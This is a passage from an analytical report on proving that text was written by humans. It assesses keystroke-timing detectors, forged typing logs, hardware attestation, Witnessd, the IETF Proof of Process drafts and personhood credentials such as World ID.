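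Mehta's detectors also use wording, which may account for some of the improvement. But in Roh and colleagues' experiment, key timings alone were enough to identify every copied answer, with few false alarms. Against people who copy without trying to hide it, timing is much more informative than the January paper suggests.

An average error of 8% might be low enough to be useful to a data company, though a teacher could not accuse anybody on that evidence. If half of all submissions were copied and the company dropped every flagged answer, copied text would make up between 4% and 11% of what remained, depending on which of the two error rates is for copied text that goes unflagged and which is for original text that gets flagged.

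### Copiers who act the part

The copiers in those experiments were not asked to disguise their copying. The most obvious disguise is to copy only part of the text. Condrey describes a writer who types out a chatbot's argument but composes the transitions and topic sentences, which would add real pauses for thought. Condrey expects this to be harder to detect than straight copying, which seems right, but did not test it.

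The closest evidence comes from 1,446 recorded sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from GPT-3. δ averaged 1.17 in sessions where writers accepted fewer than half of the suggestions and 1.25 where they accepted at least half, compared with 0.99 for people writing alone. By this measure, the typing looked, if anything, more human when the text included more machine writing. However, these writers used a different editor, and stopping to read suggestions would itself produce irregular gaps.

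People can also change their typing on purpose. Condrey cites a 2013 experiment in which volunteers used feedback to imitate another person's typing rhythm and fool a system that checks identity. Condrey's January paper puts their success rate at 20–40%, while *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, published in March, puts it at 80% or more, so the true rate is unclear. Imitating a particular person is also a different task from imitating someone who is thinking as they write. It may be harder, since the imitator has to match one person's rhythm rather than type like any plausible writer.

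### Forged timing

When timing is forged, the entire log is false. Condrey generated 2,000 sessions of artificial timing using three increasingly sophisticated methods, and all of them passed the bot threshold. Five classifiers, each using seven timing features, accepted at least 99.8% of the sessions as human, although the same classifiers had distinguished people from simple bots without error.

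Raising the threshold on δ catches more forgeries but also rejects more honest writers:

| Threshold on δ | Honest sessions rejected | Most human-like forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.70 | 5.9% | 74.0% |
| 0.80 | 16.3% | 59.0% |
| 0.90 | 32.6% | 44.0% |
| 1.00 | 52.7% | 31.2% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the test rejects a third of honest writers and still accepts 44% of the best forgeries. At 1.00, it rejects most honest writers.

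These results again depend on how Condrey set up the detectors. Condrey trained the five classifiers to separate people from very regular bots, with no forgeries in the training data, so they classified anything with human-like irregularity as human. Yet each kind of forgery differed strongly from real typing on at least three of the seven features, so a detector trained on forgeries ought to do better. Mehta and colleagues tested whether it does.

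They forged timings for chatbot-assisted text in two ways, using either the same student's earlier typing or the pooled typing of many people. The table shows how often each detector accepted the forged samples as honest work.

| Detector | Forged from the student's own typing | Forged from pooled typing | After retraining on such forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 97.3% | 97.2% | 0% |
| CatBoost | 93.3% | 96.8% | 0% |
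| TypeNet | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Mehta and colleagues call these figures "false reject rates". Their paper uses that term in one place for plagiarized text that the detector accepts and in another for honest text that it flags. Every sample in this test was forged, so here the figures must be the share of forgeries that the detector accepted.

The tree-based detectors accepted forged logs more often than honest ones. On ordinary data from the same students, LightGBM's two error rates were 13.5% and 24.8%. Whichever is the false-alarm rate, LightGBM accepted at most 86.5% of honest answers, compared with 97% of forged ones. CatBoost showed the same pattern.

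Retraining the detectors cut the acceptance rate to zero, but the new training data came from the same forging method as the test. Mehta and colleagues found that the forged samples became easy to separate from the rest once the detectors had seen some, which suggests that the method leaves recognizable traces. They say the result does not imply robustness to other forgeries. They also give no false-alarm rate for the retrained detectors, so how often they would flag honest writers is unknown. Condrey found traces in forged timing too, and expects forgers to remove them once defenders start looking for them.

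TypeNet rejected every forgery without retraining. Mehta and colleagues think this is because it reads key presses in order, and they may be right. But in ordinary use TypeNet misclassified more than a quarter of honest answers and more than a quarter of plagiarized ones, so it would be a poor test on its own. Running it alongside a tree-based detector might work better, and Mehta and colleagues suggest a hybrid as future work.

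The test in Mehta's study shows that software can imitate typing patterns well enough to fool an unprepared detector. Rajesh Kumar, one of Mehta's co-authors, told Ferlazzo (2026), in *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*, that typing patterns are "far, far harder to imitate", which may well be true for a person trying to imitate them by hand. Kumar also said the method is not ready to decide misconduct cases by itself and needs testing outside the laboratory.

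Protecting the recorder is probably the better defense against forged timing. Mehta and colleagues assume that students using their system cannot inject false key events, which would rule out their own attack. Condrey thinks an ordinary user of a web-based editor could inject them, but that a locked-down exam browser, or timestamps sealed by a protected chip, could prevent this. Neither measure would stop anyone from retyping an essay shown on a phone.

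### Checking pauses against content

Condrey's main proposal against copy-typing is to use evidence tied to the meaning of the text. The March paper argues that even timing data can provide this, by showing whether a writer slows down before difficult words. A forger would have to place pauses that fit the content at the level of words, clauses and sentences at once, with revisions to match. Condrey reports a d of 1.82 between composing and copying on this measure. By the January formula, that gives an error of Φ(−0.91), or 18%. This is lower than the 26% that Condrey dismissed as useless for security decisions, but the test would still misjudge nearly one text in five.

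*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* concedes that someone who memorizes a text and rehearses typing it with suitable pauses could plausibly pass. Condrey estimates that preparing 1,500 words this way would take 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as writing them, and concludes that the cheat would gain nothing. The estimate is not based on observed attempts. Typing the text at 50 words a minute would add half an hour, but composing 1,500 words at the pace of the KLiCKe essays would take about two hours, so rehearsed copying could still be quicker. It would also suit someone who cannot write a good essay.

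Condrey also proposes comparing sessions, on the theory that a faked pattern is hard to keep up over many documents. But the study of middle-school students found that most keystroke features vary widely from one assignment to the next in the same honest writer, so a checker would have trouble telling a faker's inconsistency from normal variation.

Mehta and colleagues report an F1 score of about 91 on copied chatbot text. Condrey also cites their work as support but gives the score as above 97, which comes from a test that pooled all four of their datasets. Neither score shows that the pattern is hard to fake, because the people copying text were not trying to look as if they were composing it.

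### Checking revisions and asking questions

Condrey also proposes that a detector compare the number of revisions that change the meaning with the number that correct typos, and flag sessions with too few changes in meaning. The proposal fits the large difference in insertions that Crossley and colleagues found between composed and copied essays.

Some honest writers hardly revise, and neither do people typing up a handwritten draft. Deceivers can make mistakes on purpose and then correct them, and Condrey accepts that they will. The checker would also need every intermediate state of the document, including sentences the writer deleted. Condrey estimates that storing these states would take five to ten times as much space as the text itself.

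The editor could also interrupt the writer to ask for a one-sentence summary of the argument so far, or the reason for choosing a particular example. Condrey expects a copier who has not taken in the text to answer slowly and vaguely. For a company buying essays, this seems to me the weakest of the proposals. A copier who has just typed 800 words about tidal power probably remembers enough to summarize them, and can get an answer to either question from the phone that supplied the essay. Interruptions would also break honest writers' train of thought and disturb the pauses that the rest of the system is meant to measure.

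Condrey also mentions eye tracking, since people composing text reread their own writing and people copying it read a source. It is unclear whether this would catch someone who glances at a phone under the desk or memorizes a paragraph at a time. Condrey tested none of these defenses on people trying to beat them, and says no single one is enough against a cheat who adapts.

### Certificates for typing that looks human

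Condrey's later proposals for certifying text are open to the objection in the January paper. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) describes a certificate showing that a writer's typing features fall within the normal human range, without revealing the features. Condrey calls this proof of human authorship, but the January paper's main point was that the copiers' typing also fell within that range.

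At the design's error rates, a forger with a 5.8% chance of passing each check, at one check every 30 seconds, would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁴⁸ of passing every check for an hour, if passing one did not make passing the next more likely. That assumption fails for a copy-typist, who passes every check for the same reason, which is that a person really is typing. A longer session therefore gives no extra protection against copying. Only the design's further requirement, that the text grow in a way consistent with human editing, might catch a copier, and that brings back all the difficulties with revisions.

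The draft technical standard *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026) has a similar gap. It would require checkers to compare pauses with the difficulty of the text and examine the pattern of corrections. They would also estimate the cost of a forgery by adding up the computing needed to prove that time has passed, the computing needed to imitate human typing, and the price of special hardware. The draft describes these sums as "economic estimates, not cryptographic guarantees". They assume a forger who wants to save on computing. Someone copying an essay by hand really does spend the time and needs no computing to imitate human typing, so the main expense is about ten minutes' work for every 500 words, which the formula does not count.

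## Signed writing records and hardware attestation

A digital signature does little to stop someone from forging a keystroke log, because the forger owns the computer that makes the log and holds the signing key. Hardware attestation is meant to protect the key, and ideally the recorder, from tampering even by the computer's owner.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a remote party which software it is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, defined the usual terms in 2023. The attester is the machine that makes the statement, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result. If a data company bought certified essays, the writer's computer would be the attester, a checking service the verifier, and the company the relying party.

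In many PCs the work falls to a small protected chip called a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The chip uses the secret key but never gives it out.
2. As the computer starts, each program computes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the input changes. The chip folds each hash into a register that software can add to but cannot set:

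   new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on which programs were loaded and in what order.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so the machine cannot replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the register.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, and compares the register with the value that approved software would produce.
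6. The relying party receives the verdict.

A good verdict means that approved programs loaded in the approved order. If somebody exploited a bug in one of them after startup, the register would look the same. An approved program will also process false data the same way it processes true data.

Most uses of attestation assume that the machine's owner wants an accurate result, as when a company checks its own servers for malware. An author who sells a chatbot's essay as human-written wants the check to give a false result. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) calls this situation trust inversion. Many of the published systems for proving human input were designed for owners who want an accurate result.

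### Proving that somebody touched the machine

In 2009, networks of hijacked home computers sent most of the world's spam. That year, *Not-a-Bot*, by Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, used a TPM to start a small trusted program underneath the operating system, where it could monitor the keyboard and mouse directly. To send a message, an email program requested an attestation, which the trusted program signed only if somebody had just pressed a key or clicked. The signature covered the whole message, including the sender and recipient, so malware could not reuse it for another email.

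Gummadi and colleagues tested the idea on a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel, combined with recorded spam and bots that adapted to the system. They estimated that it would stop 92% of the spam that an ordinary filter missed and would flag no legitimate mail. A bot could still wait for the owner to type and then claim the attestation for its own message, but only at the rate of the owner's activity, and at most once a second.

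Gummadi and colleagues' system certified an entire email on the basis of one key press, which is one reason it is harder to apply to essays. They considered a stricter design that would remember recent keystrokes and attest to how much of the message matched them, but dropped it because people switch windows, delete, paste and overwrite, which made the matching very complicated. Anyone certifying a long document has to deal with the same behavior. They also assumed that computer owners might be careless but would not tamper with their own hardware, which is reasonable for spam victims but not for people paid by the essay.

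Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from automated traffic, tried something similar in 2021 as a replacement for CAPTCHAs, such as puzzles that ask visitors to pick out traffic lights. Meunier explains in *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs* that the visitor clicks a button, plugs in a USB security key and touches it. The key signs Cloudflare's challenge, and Cloudflare follows the certificates back to a manufacturer it trusts. Keys from the same batch, normally at least 100,000, share a certificate, so the signature shows the type of key without identifying its owner. Cloudflare later extended the experiment to biometric sensors such as Apple's Face ID.

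In *Let The Right One In*, Whalen, Meunier and colleagues (2022) analyzed 1,896 sessions from a public demonstration. About half of the attempts succeeded, and completing the task took 10.6 seconds, roughly half as long as a picture puzzle. They acknowledge that a machine could press a touch key, though they consider biometric sensors resistant to this. Meunier responded that a drinking-bird toy tapping the key would still complete challenges more slowly than professional CAPTCHA-solving services.

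That answer makes sense for web traffic, where the aim is to make automation expensive. It is much weaker for text, because the touch has no connection to the words. At 10.6 seconds per touch, one person could vouch for about 340 chatbot essays an hour.

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, require even less of the user. When a website requests a token, an iPhone or Mac uses its protected chip to show Apple that it is a genuine device, and Apple also checks that the user's account is in good standing. A separate company then signs a token that the device passes to the website. This design keeps Apple from learning which site the person is visiting and the site from learning who the person is. Because the user need not touch anything, the token is evidence of a genuine device and account, but not that a person is typing.

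### Signed history for pictures and text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and several other companies founded in 2021, has a standard for signing the content itself. The standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. The manifest can record which device or program made the file and how someone edited it later, and it contains a hash of the content. If anyone alters the file without adding a new signed entry, the hash no longer matches. Anyone can also delete the manifest, so a file without one may still be genuine.

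Leica released the first camera with built-in C2PA signing, the M11-P, in 2023, and other manufacturers followed. Cameras suit hardware attestation fairly well because the sensor that captures the light is inside the device that signs the image. But even a perfectly secure camera will sign a photograph of a computer screen, much as a keystroke log will record a person typing out text copied from elsewhere.

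Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025, and within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, had used a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken. He did this without photographing a screen, breaking the cryptography or extracting the key. The camera's software passed the wrong image to the component that signs. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued for it. Verifiers stop trusting a revoked certificate entirely, because revocation cannot single out the false picture, so photographers who had used the feature honestly also lost their proof.

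A C2PA manifest can also go into a PDF, and recent versions of the standard allow one to be embedded in plain text using invisible characters. Retyping the text removes the manifest, as would any cleaning step that strips unusual characters. The larger difficulty is that text has no equivalent of the camera's sensor. A publisher can sign an article and declare that a person wrote it, and the signature reliably shows who made the declaration but not whether it is true. Condrey (2026) makes the same point in *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)*, writing that such standards track what happens to a work after its creation and do not show how it was written.

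### What Witnessd records

Witnessd, which Condrey published in February 2026, tries to fill that gap by signing the writing as it happens. At every key press the software adds a delay of between 0.5 and 3 milliseconds, too short for the writer to notice. The length of the delay comes from an HMAC, a hash computed with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can recompute the result, and nobody without it can predict the result. For key press number i, the delay in microseconds is

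Jᵢ = 500 + (HMAC_S(i, Hᵢ, tᵢ, Zᵢ, Bᵢ, Jᵢ₋₁) mod 2500)

S is a secret created for the session, and Hᵢ is a hash of the document at time tᵢ. Zᵢ encodes the keyboard zones of the last two keys, and Bᵢ is the time between them in steps of 50 milliseconds. The formula also includes the previous delay, so the entries form a chain. Condrey calls this a jitter seal. The verifier recomputes every delay with S and rejects the record if any differs. The record contains no characters, so it does not reveal what the person wrote.

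Witnessd also tries to establish when the writing took place. Its delay function squares a number over and over:

y = x^(2^T) mod N

When T is about a million, the computer must do about a million squarings one after another, and extra processors do not help. A verifier can confirm the answer with about 40 operations. Each calculation starts from the previous checkpoint, so a chain of them proves that a minimum amount of computing time passed. This works only if nobody knows the prime factors of N, because they allow a shortcut. Condrey therefore recommends a version without such a secret for real deployments.

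Condrey reports that each calculation takes about 50 milliseconds, so 300 checkpoints at that setting would prove only 15 seconds of elapsed time. Covering the 47-minute session in his worked example would take about 56,000 such calculations run back to back, or much longer ones.

An outside timestamp sets the latest possible date for a writing record. Witnessd can get one by sending a hash of the record to a timestamp authority or having the hash included in the Bitcoin blockchain. This could be useful to a corpus builder even if every other part of the system failed. A text with a trustworthy timestamp from before a model's release cannot have come from that model, although it may have come from an older one.

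Witnessd compares the key presses that reach applications with those reported by the keyboard hardware, and accepts a key press only if it appears in both streams within 50 milliseconds. Key presses faked by ordinary software appear only in the first stream. Where a TPM or similar chip is available, it can sign the state of the machine, keep a counter that never decreases, and release secrets only when the machine is in an approved state.

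### What the 31,000 trials test

Condrey ran 1,000 genuine seal records and 30,000 forged ones through the verifier. It accepted every genuine record and rejected every forgery. The paper's proof explains why forgers without the secret should fail. They would have to guess every delay, and with 2,500 possible values for each of n key presses, the chance of guessing all of them is

(1/2500)ⁿ

For 50 key presses, the chance that a guess succeeds is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰, so 30,000 attempts were not needed to show that guessing fails. The trials are a useful test of the code, since a mistake in the checking program might have let some forgeries through. They do not measure how often a cheating author would succeed, and no trial compared people composing with people copying.

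The proof assumes that the forger can see hashes of the document but does not have S. This fits a stranger trying to fake someone else's writing record, but not the author, whose own computer creates S and keeps it in memory during the session. Condrey acknowledges that anyone with access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, can read S and forge evidence. A forger with S would pass every time, because the verifier only checks whether the delays match the ones S produces. The proof therefore does not cover a dishonest author who controls the machine, the person a data company most needs to worry about.

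The other parts of Witnessd fare differently against such an author.

| Part | What it shows about an honest machine | If the author controls the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter seal | Key presses accompanied the document as it grew | Forgeable, because the secret is readable |
| Delay function | At least this much computing time passed | Still holds |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by this date | Still holds |
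| Comparison of key-press streams | The keys came from a hardware device | Forgeable |
| TPM | Approved software loaded at startup | Holds only if the verifier demands a strict state and no later exploit occurred |
| Chain of hashes | Nobody changed the history afterwards | Holds only for what an outside timestamp already covers |

Only the evidence about time survives. This is consistent with the security levels listed in Condrey's paper, where a TPM protects against an administrator. Protecting against a kernel-level attacker requires a keyboard that can attest to its input, which writers generally do not have.

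Condrey argues that a skeptic should have to say exactly what went wrong, though he does not claim that forgery is impossible. Investigators can examine a specific claim such as "someone altered the kernel between 14:00 and 14:47", but "it could have been faked" is too vague to test. If each part of the system relies on a separate source of trust, a skeptic has to make several specific claims at once, which helps honest authors.

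This argument works well in a dispute over a single manuscript. A novelist accused of using a chatbot could point to months of timestamped drafts, which a fraud would have had to plan ahead to produce. It works less well when one attack can defeat several parts of the system. The paper requires that breaking one part should not help break another, but an author who controls the kernel can get past both the seal and the key-press comparison in one step. A skeptic then needs to allege only that the author interfered with their own computer, and the best evidence for or against that is on the same computer.

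A buyer of a million essays needs to know what share of those that pass are false, because it does not want to argue about each one. The Witnessd trials do not provide that figure.

### Moving the recorder into protected hardware

In the March 2026 paper on trust inversion, Condrey writes that software-only evidence provides "zero assurance" when a text's author controls the platform. Condrey proposes running the recorder inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system. The enclave receives key presses, computes the timing features, creates a checkpoint every 30 seconds and signs it with a key that never leaves the enclave. The text's author can crash the enclave or cut its network connection, but cannot edit the record inside it.

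On an Intel server processor this worked cheaply. Each checkpoint took 63 milliseconds, compared with 51 outside the enclave, and in simulations the recorder was running 99.95% of the time despite crashes. The catch is where the key presses come from. Condrey describes three levels of assurance:

- Software: the author's own writing program passes events to the enclave over a protected channel. The author can still feed in invented events.
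- Operating system: the events come from the kernel, so inventing them requires control of the kernel.
- Hardware: a protected path confirms that the events came from a physical input device.

At the software level, the enclave signs whatever typing the author's program sends. The paper's main security theorem bounds the chance of producing accepted evidence "without genuine human input through the enclave", but its proof covers forged signatures, forged chains and leaked keys, not false input arriving through the normal channel. Condrey concedes in the limitations that an enclave at this level cannot tell real input from fabricated input. The remaining defense is to judge whether the typing looks genuine. Condrey reports an AUROC of 0.78 for telling genuine KLiCKe essays from four grades of forgery.

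The hardware level would deal with this, but Condrey did not build it. Condrey's example of that level uses TrustZone, a protected mode in the Arm processors found in phones, and leaves the implementation to future work. The version Condrey tested uses Intel SGX, which Intel's newer desktop processors lack, so it would not run on many writers' own machines. Not-a-Bot had a trusted path from the keyboard in 2009, but it relied on owners not to tamper with their hardware.

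The theorem also assumes that at least 64 bits of the enclave's secret state stay hidden from an attacker who watches it from outside, for instance by timing its use of memory. Condrey's own rough calculation guarantees only 33. It assumes 300 key presses per 30-second checkpoint, which is fast typing. People composing the KLiCKe essays pressed about 40 keys in 30 seconds, and at that rate the same calculation would guarantee only four or five bits. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can extract 97% of the information, which Condrey calls extremely conservative. The real number of hidden bits may therefore be much higher, but nobody has measured it.

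Elapsed time can also be easy to fake. A four-hour session produces 480 checkpoints, and at 63 milliseconds each, the calculations would take only about 30 seconds if run without waiting. When the writer is online, the verifier can watch the checkpoints arrive over four hours, which is far better evidence than the calculations, but an offline session lacks this check. Condrey argues that the typing data needed for each step is unpredictable, but an author who invents the typing does not have to predict it.

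### The IETF drafts

Condrey has also tried to turn this work into a standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless its author revises it, and it has no official standing until one of the organization's publication streams adopts it.

Early versions state limits on what the evidence supports. The original version, Condrey's *Proof of Process* (2026), distinguishes between claims that a verifier can confirm from the evidence alone, such as the order of checkpoints and the minimum time between them, and claims that require trust in the author's device, such as the source of the typing. The next version, also titled *Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026), lists claims that the protocol does not support, starting with whether a text is human or AI. It describes input with human-like rhythm only as "consistent with human input". However, the same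 draft's abstract contradicts this by claiming that verifiers can "cryptographically distinguish" human typing from algorithmic generation.

That version also includes a check for changes of source within a document. A text that starts with varied typing and ends with an unbroken run of insertions might show that the writer switched to copying halfway through. Someone who copied the whole text would show one steady pattern, which the draft labels "single source, stable process". The draft notes that copying tends to produce few revisions, but leaves the recipient to decide what this means.

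On 16 March 2026, the IETF held a session that helps decide where new proposals should go, according to its agenda (IETF, 2026). In slides for the session, Condrey asks the IETF to send the work to its remote attestation working group, or else to have an area director sponsor it. The main protocol draft expired in August, six months after its last revision. No publication stream had taken it up, and the IETF has archived it.

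The renamed CPoP draft dates from March, the same month as the session, and was due to expire on 26 September. It is an individual submission intended for experimental status, whereas an earlier version was intended to become a standard. The accompanying code, LF Decentralized Trust's *cpop-protocol 0.2.0*, is part of a Linux Foundation program for early projects. These are currently one company's proposals with working code, and a certificate based on them would not comply with any IETF standard.

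The most useful addition in CPoP may be tool receipts. When a writer uses an AI program that supports them, the program signs a statement of what it contributed, and the writing record includes that statement. Receipts can help people who want to disclose mixed authorship accurately, such as a screenwriter showing a studio which passages had AI help. They don't detect a writer who retypes text from a chatbot on a phone, because no receipt reaches the computer being typed on.

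CPoP also treats the author as the main adversary, and states that hardware attestation has value only if the author cannot access the hardware's root of trust. Most home computers meet that condition only partly at best.

### Typed AI text still passes

Even if a future laptop fully met the condition, with a protected recorder, an attested keyboard and outside timestamps every few minutes, the man copying 800 words on tidal power would still receive a valid record. Condrey states in the Witnessd paper that a person who types out AI-generated text produces valid evidence, and treats this as a limit on every proof based on the writing process.

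Condrey describes the remaining protection as economic, because a forger has to spend time typing the text. But organized fraudsters can hire typists, as the paper notes, at a cost proportional to the amount of text. At 50 words a minute, one typist would take about eight working weeks to type a million words. In Condrey's table of remaining attacks, typing out AI text is the only one that works with the lowest level of access to the computer.

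## Personhood credentials

Personhood credentials concern the writer, whereas hardware attestation concerns the machine. Neither can show where the words came from, but personhood credentials let a buyer of text count the people it deals with and so limit how much text each of them certifies.

Adler and colleagues based their 2024 proposal on the assumption that AI systems cannot appear in person or break strong cryptography. The proposal limits each person to one credential per issuer and requires that nobody can trace where the holder uses the credential, even if the issuer and the services that accept it pool their records.

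### Enrolling, proving and coming back

Suppose a provincial government issues credentials, as British Columbia already does in a similar form, and a data company wants one account per writer.

To enroll, a writer shows the government an identity document, and officials check that he has not enrolled before. His phone generates a secret key, k, and a matching public key, which the government adds to a list of valid keys. The secret key stays on the phone. The government can record that an ID number has been used to enroll without recording which key went with it. It should also not record enrollment times, because matching times could link an ID number to its key.

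When the writer opens an account with the data company, his phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I know the secret key for one of the public keys on this list". If the list holds two million keys, the company learns only that he is one of two million people.

That alone would let him open a thousand accounts, so the phone also sends a number called a nullifier:

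N = H(k, name of the service)

The phone computes a number N by hashing its secret key k with the service's name, and the proof also shows that N came from k. If the writer tries to open a second account, his phone can only produce the same N, and the service turns him away. Another service's name gives an unrelated number, so two services cannot tell that they share a customer. The government cannot work out N, because it has the public key but not k. The idea comes from digital cash, where it stops people from spending the same coin twice.

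The nullifier acts as the writer's pseudonym on one service. The company can use it to ban the writer or count his submissions, and Adler and colleagues note that a service could allow each person three accounts instead of one. The cryptography only prevents the writer from being traced through the credential. Browser tracking still works, and a company that pays writers usually has their bank details. Anonymity would matter more on forums and review sites, whose text reaches developers through web crawls.

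If someone loses the phone that holds their key, an issuer that kept no link between person and key cannot tell which key to cancel, and issuing a replacement leaves two in circulation. Keeping the link reduces privacy somewhat. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates, so that a lost or stolen credential soon stops working.

### How an issuer tells people apart

Every issuer needs a way to tell whether two applicants are different people. Adler and colleagues call this the root of trust, and they disagree among themselves about which method is best.

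| Root of trust | What a person needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | A passport, tax number or similar | Some people have none and others have several; photos of documents are easy to fake |
| Biometrics | A scan of a face, finger or iris, often on special equipment | False matches, tampered scanners, and body data that nobody can replace after a leak |
| Meeting in person | To be at a set place at a set time | Distance, illness and work; organizers who invent attendees |
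| Social vouching | Acquaintances who are already in the system | One person with two separate circles can enroll twice; isolated people cannot enroll at all |

Identity documents are the easiest starting point for personhood credentials because governments have already done most of the checking. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, which software can verify without relying on a photograph. But about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a government could issue documents for people who don't exist.

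People can show that they are distinct individuals by meeting in person, without documents or scanners. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in several places at the same time, and each leaves with one token, since nobody can be in two places at once. Adler and colleagues mention such events mainly as a way to choose the first trusted members of a vouching network.

Vouching systems have stayed small. Proof of Humanity, which combines vouching with a video of each applicant, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. Ide and Sharma (2025), in *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation Balancing Security, Usability, and Trust*, reviewed existing systems and found that these videos were public and clearly showed applicants' faces. Users of BrightID, which analyzes a network of social connections, complained that they could not find enough people to connect with.

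### World ID

The largest biometric system is World ID, run by World (formerly Worldcoin). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That was up from 10 million in January 2025, as reported in Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million 'verified humans' amid continued legal blocks*, an increase of about half a million people a month. The project originally hoped to verify a billion people, which would take more than 150 years at that rate.

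People enroll by visiting an Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs the face and eyes. The Orb checks that a living person is present, and the system compares the person's iris pattern with those of people already enrolled. WorldDAO, which hosts a copy of the project's white paper, presents this comparison as the hardest part of the design.

Some arithmetic shows why. Let f be the chance that one comparison wrongly matches two different people. With n people enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly rejects an honest newcomer is

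1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If scans of two different people falsely matched one time in a billion, the system would reject 1.8% of honest newcomers when it had 18 million members and 63% when it had a billion. A global system therefore needs to scan a body part that gives extremely few false matches, which is the usual argument for using irises instead of faces.

After enrollment, the process resembles the one described above. Worldcoin's developer documentation for an earlier version of World ID describes a secret key on the phone, a public counterpart on a blockchain, and a new zero-knowledge proof for every use. Version 4, released in April 2026, replaced credentials tied to one device with recoverable accounts that work on several, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. It also makes each nullifier single-use.

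People can verify themselves for a World ID with an iris scan, a selfie or a government document, and each service decides which level of verification it requires. By October 2026 people in more than 150 countries could download the app, but World's "Proof of Human" still required an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A text certificate that relied on World ID would need to state the level, since a selfie is much weaker than an iris scan as evidence that one person has only one account.

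Axios lists uses including marking real people on Tinder, reserving concert tickets for humans, and confirming that a person is behind a Docusign signature, none of which concerns who wrote a text. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) explains that a blue badge on Zoom indicates that a participant is human and is the person they claim to be. The second claim goes well beyond what an anonymous credential shows. Bain Capital and VanEck are among the financial firms adopting the technology, and will keep Orbs in their offices to enroll staff.

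### Selling, lending and farming credentials

A credential shows that somebody enrolled, but the person using it may be somebody else. In May 2023, The Block covered reports that people in China, where World did not operate, were paying as little as $30 for iris scans from Cambodia and Africa. The company admitted to "a few hundred instances" in which people were paid to enroll and the World ID went to somebody else's app. It told Gizmodo that the sellers were trading World IDs, not the scans. Either way, the buyer's phone ends up with a valid secret key, which will pass any check of the key alone.

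The trade may have continued. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that a black market in verified accounts had weakened the whole project (EtherWorld, *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*). The size of that market is unclear.

Adler and colleagues expect the one-per-person limit to make buying credentials expensive, because supply is limited and sellers give up the only one they can get. That depends on the credential being worth something to its owner. Someone whose local services don't accept World ID loses little by selling it for $30.

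Issuers can also make a purchased credential less useful. They can let the original holder recover the account, so the buyer may lose it at any time, and they can make credentials expire, so the buyer has to pay again. Checking the holder at the moment of use is a stronger defense. World's app can compare the face in front of the phone camera with the encrypted record from the Orb, and for Zoom it also compares a frame of the live video, according to ForkLog's *World Unveils Major World ID Protocol Update for the AI Era*. A buyer in another country should fail that check.

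None of this stops a credential holder who cooperates in the misuse. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check themselves and then hand the account to a bot. Similar farms already solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent each. More frequent face checks would raise a farm's costs, because the farm would have to keep its people available, but they would also annoy legitimate users.

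### What a credential adds to a text

The issuer of a personhood credential vouches for a person, not a text, so a verified holder can publish a chatbot's essay under their own credential. Holders may also be able to delegate their credentials. DL News' *Sam Altman deepens World's ties with Tinder, Zoom to fight bots* describes World's AgentKit, which lets verified people pass their credentials to AI agents so that a service can confirm that a person authorized a purchase or a booking. A buyer of human text would need to distinguish a proof presented by an agent from one presented directly by the person.

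Adler and colleagues accept that a verified person might post misleading AI content, but argue that one account can do limited harm because disinformation spreads best when many seemingly independent accounts repeat it. This argument works well for social media. A web crawler, however, can collect a page whether or not anyone has shared it, so the amount of text each person can contribute is what matters for a training corpus.

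Limiting how much text each person can submit can greatly reduce the share that is machine-written. Suppose 10,000 honest writers each contribute 2,000 words a month, or 20 million words in total. With no limit, one operator with a language model could add 180 million words and make the collection 90% machine-written. If the company accepts at most 5,000 words a month per credential, an operator who controls 100 credentials can add 500,000 words, or 2.4% of the total.

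The limit helps much less when many people each cheat a little. Suppose 32% of the 10,000 verified writers filled their whole allowance with chatbot text, matching the share of KLiCKe submissions that were plagiarized. They would supply 16 million words against 13.6 million from the honest writers, so 54% of the certified text would be machine-written. Cutting the allowance to 2,000 words would lower that share to 32%, but cutting it further would not help, because honest writers would hit the limit too.

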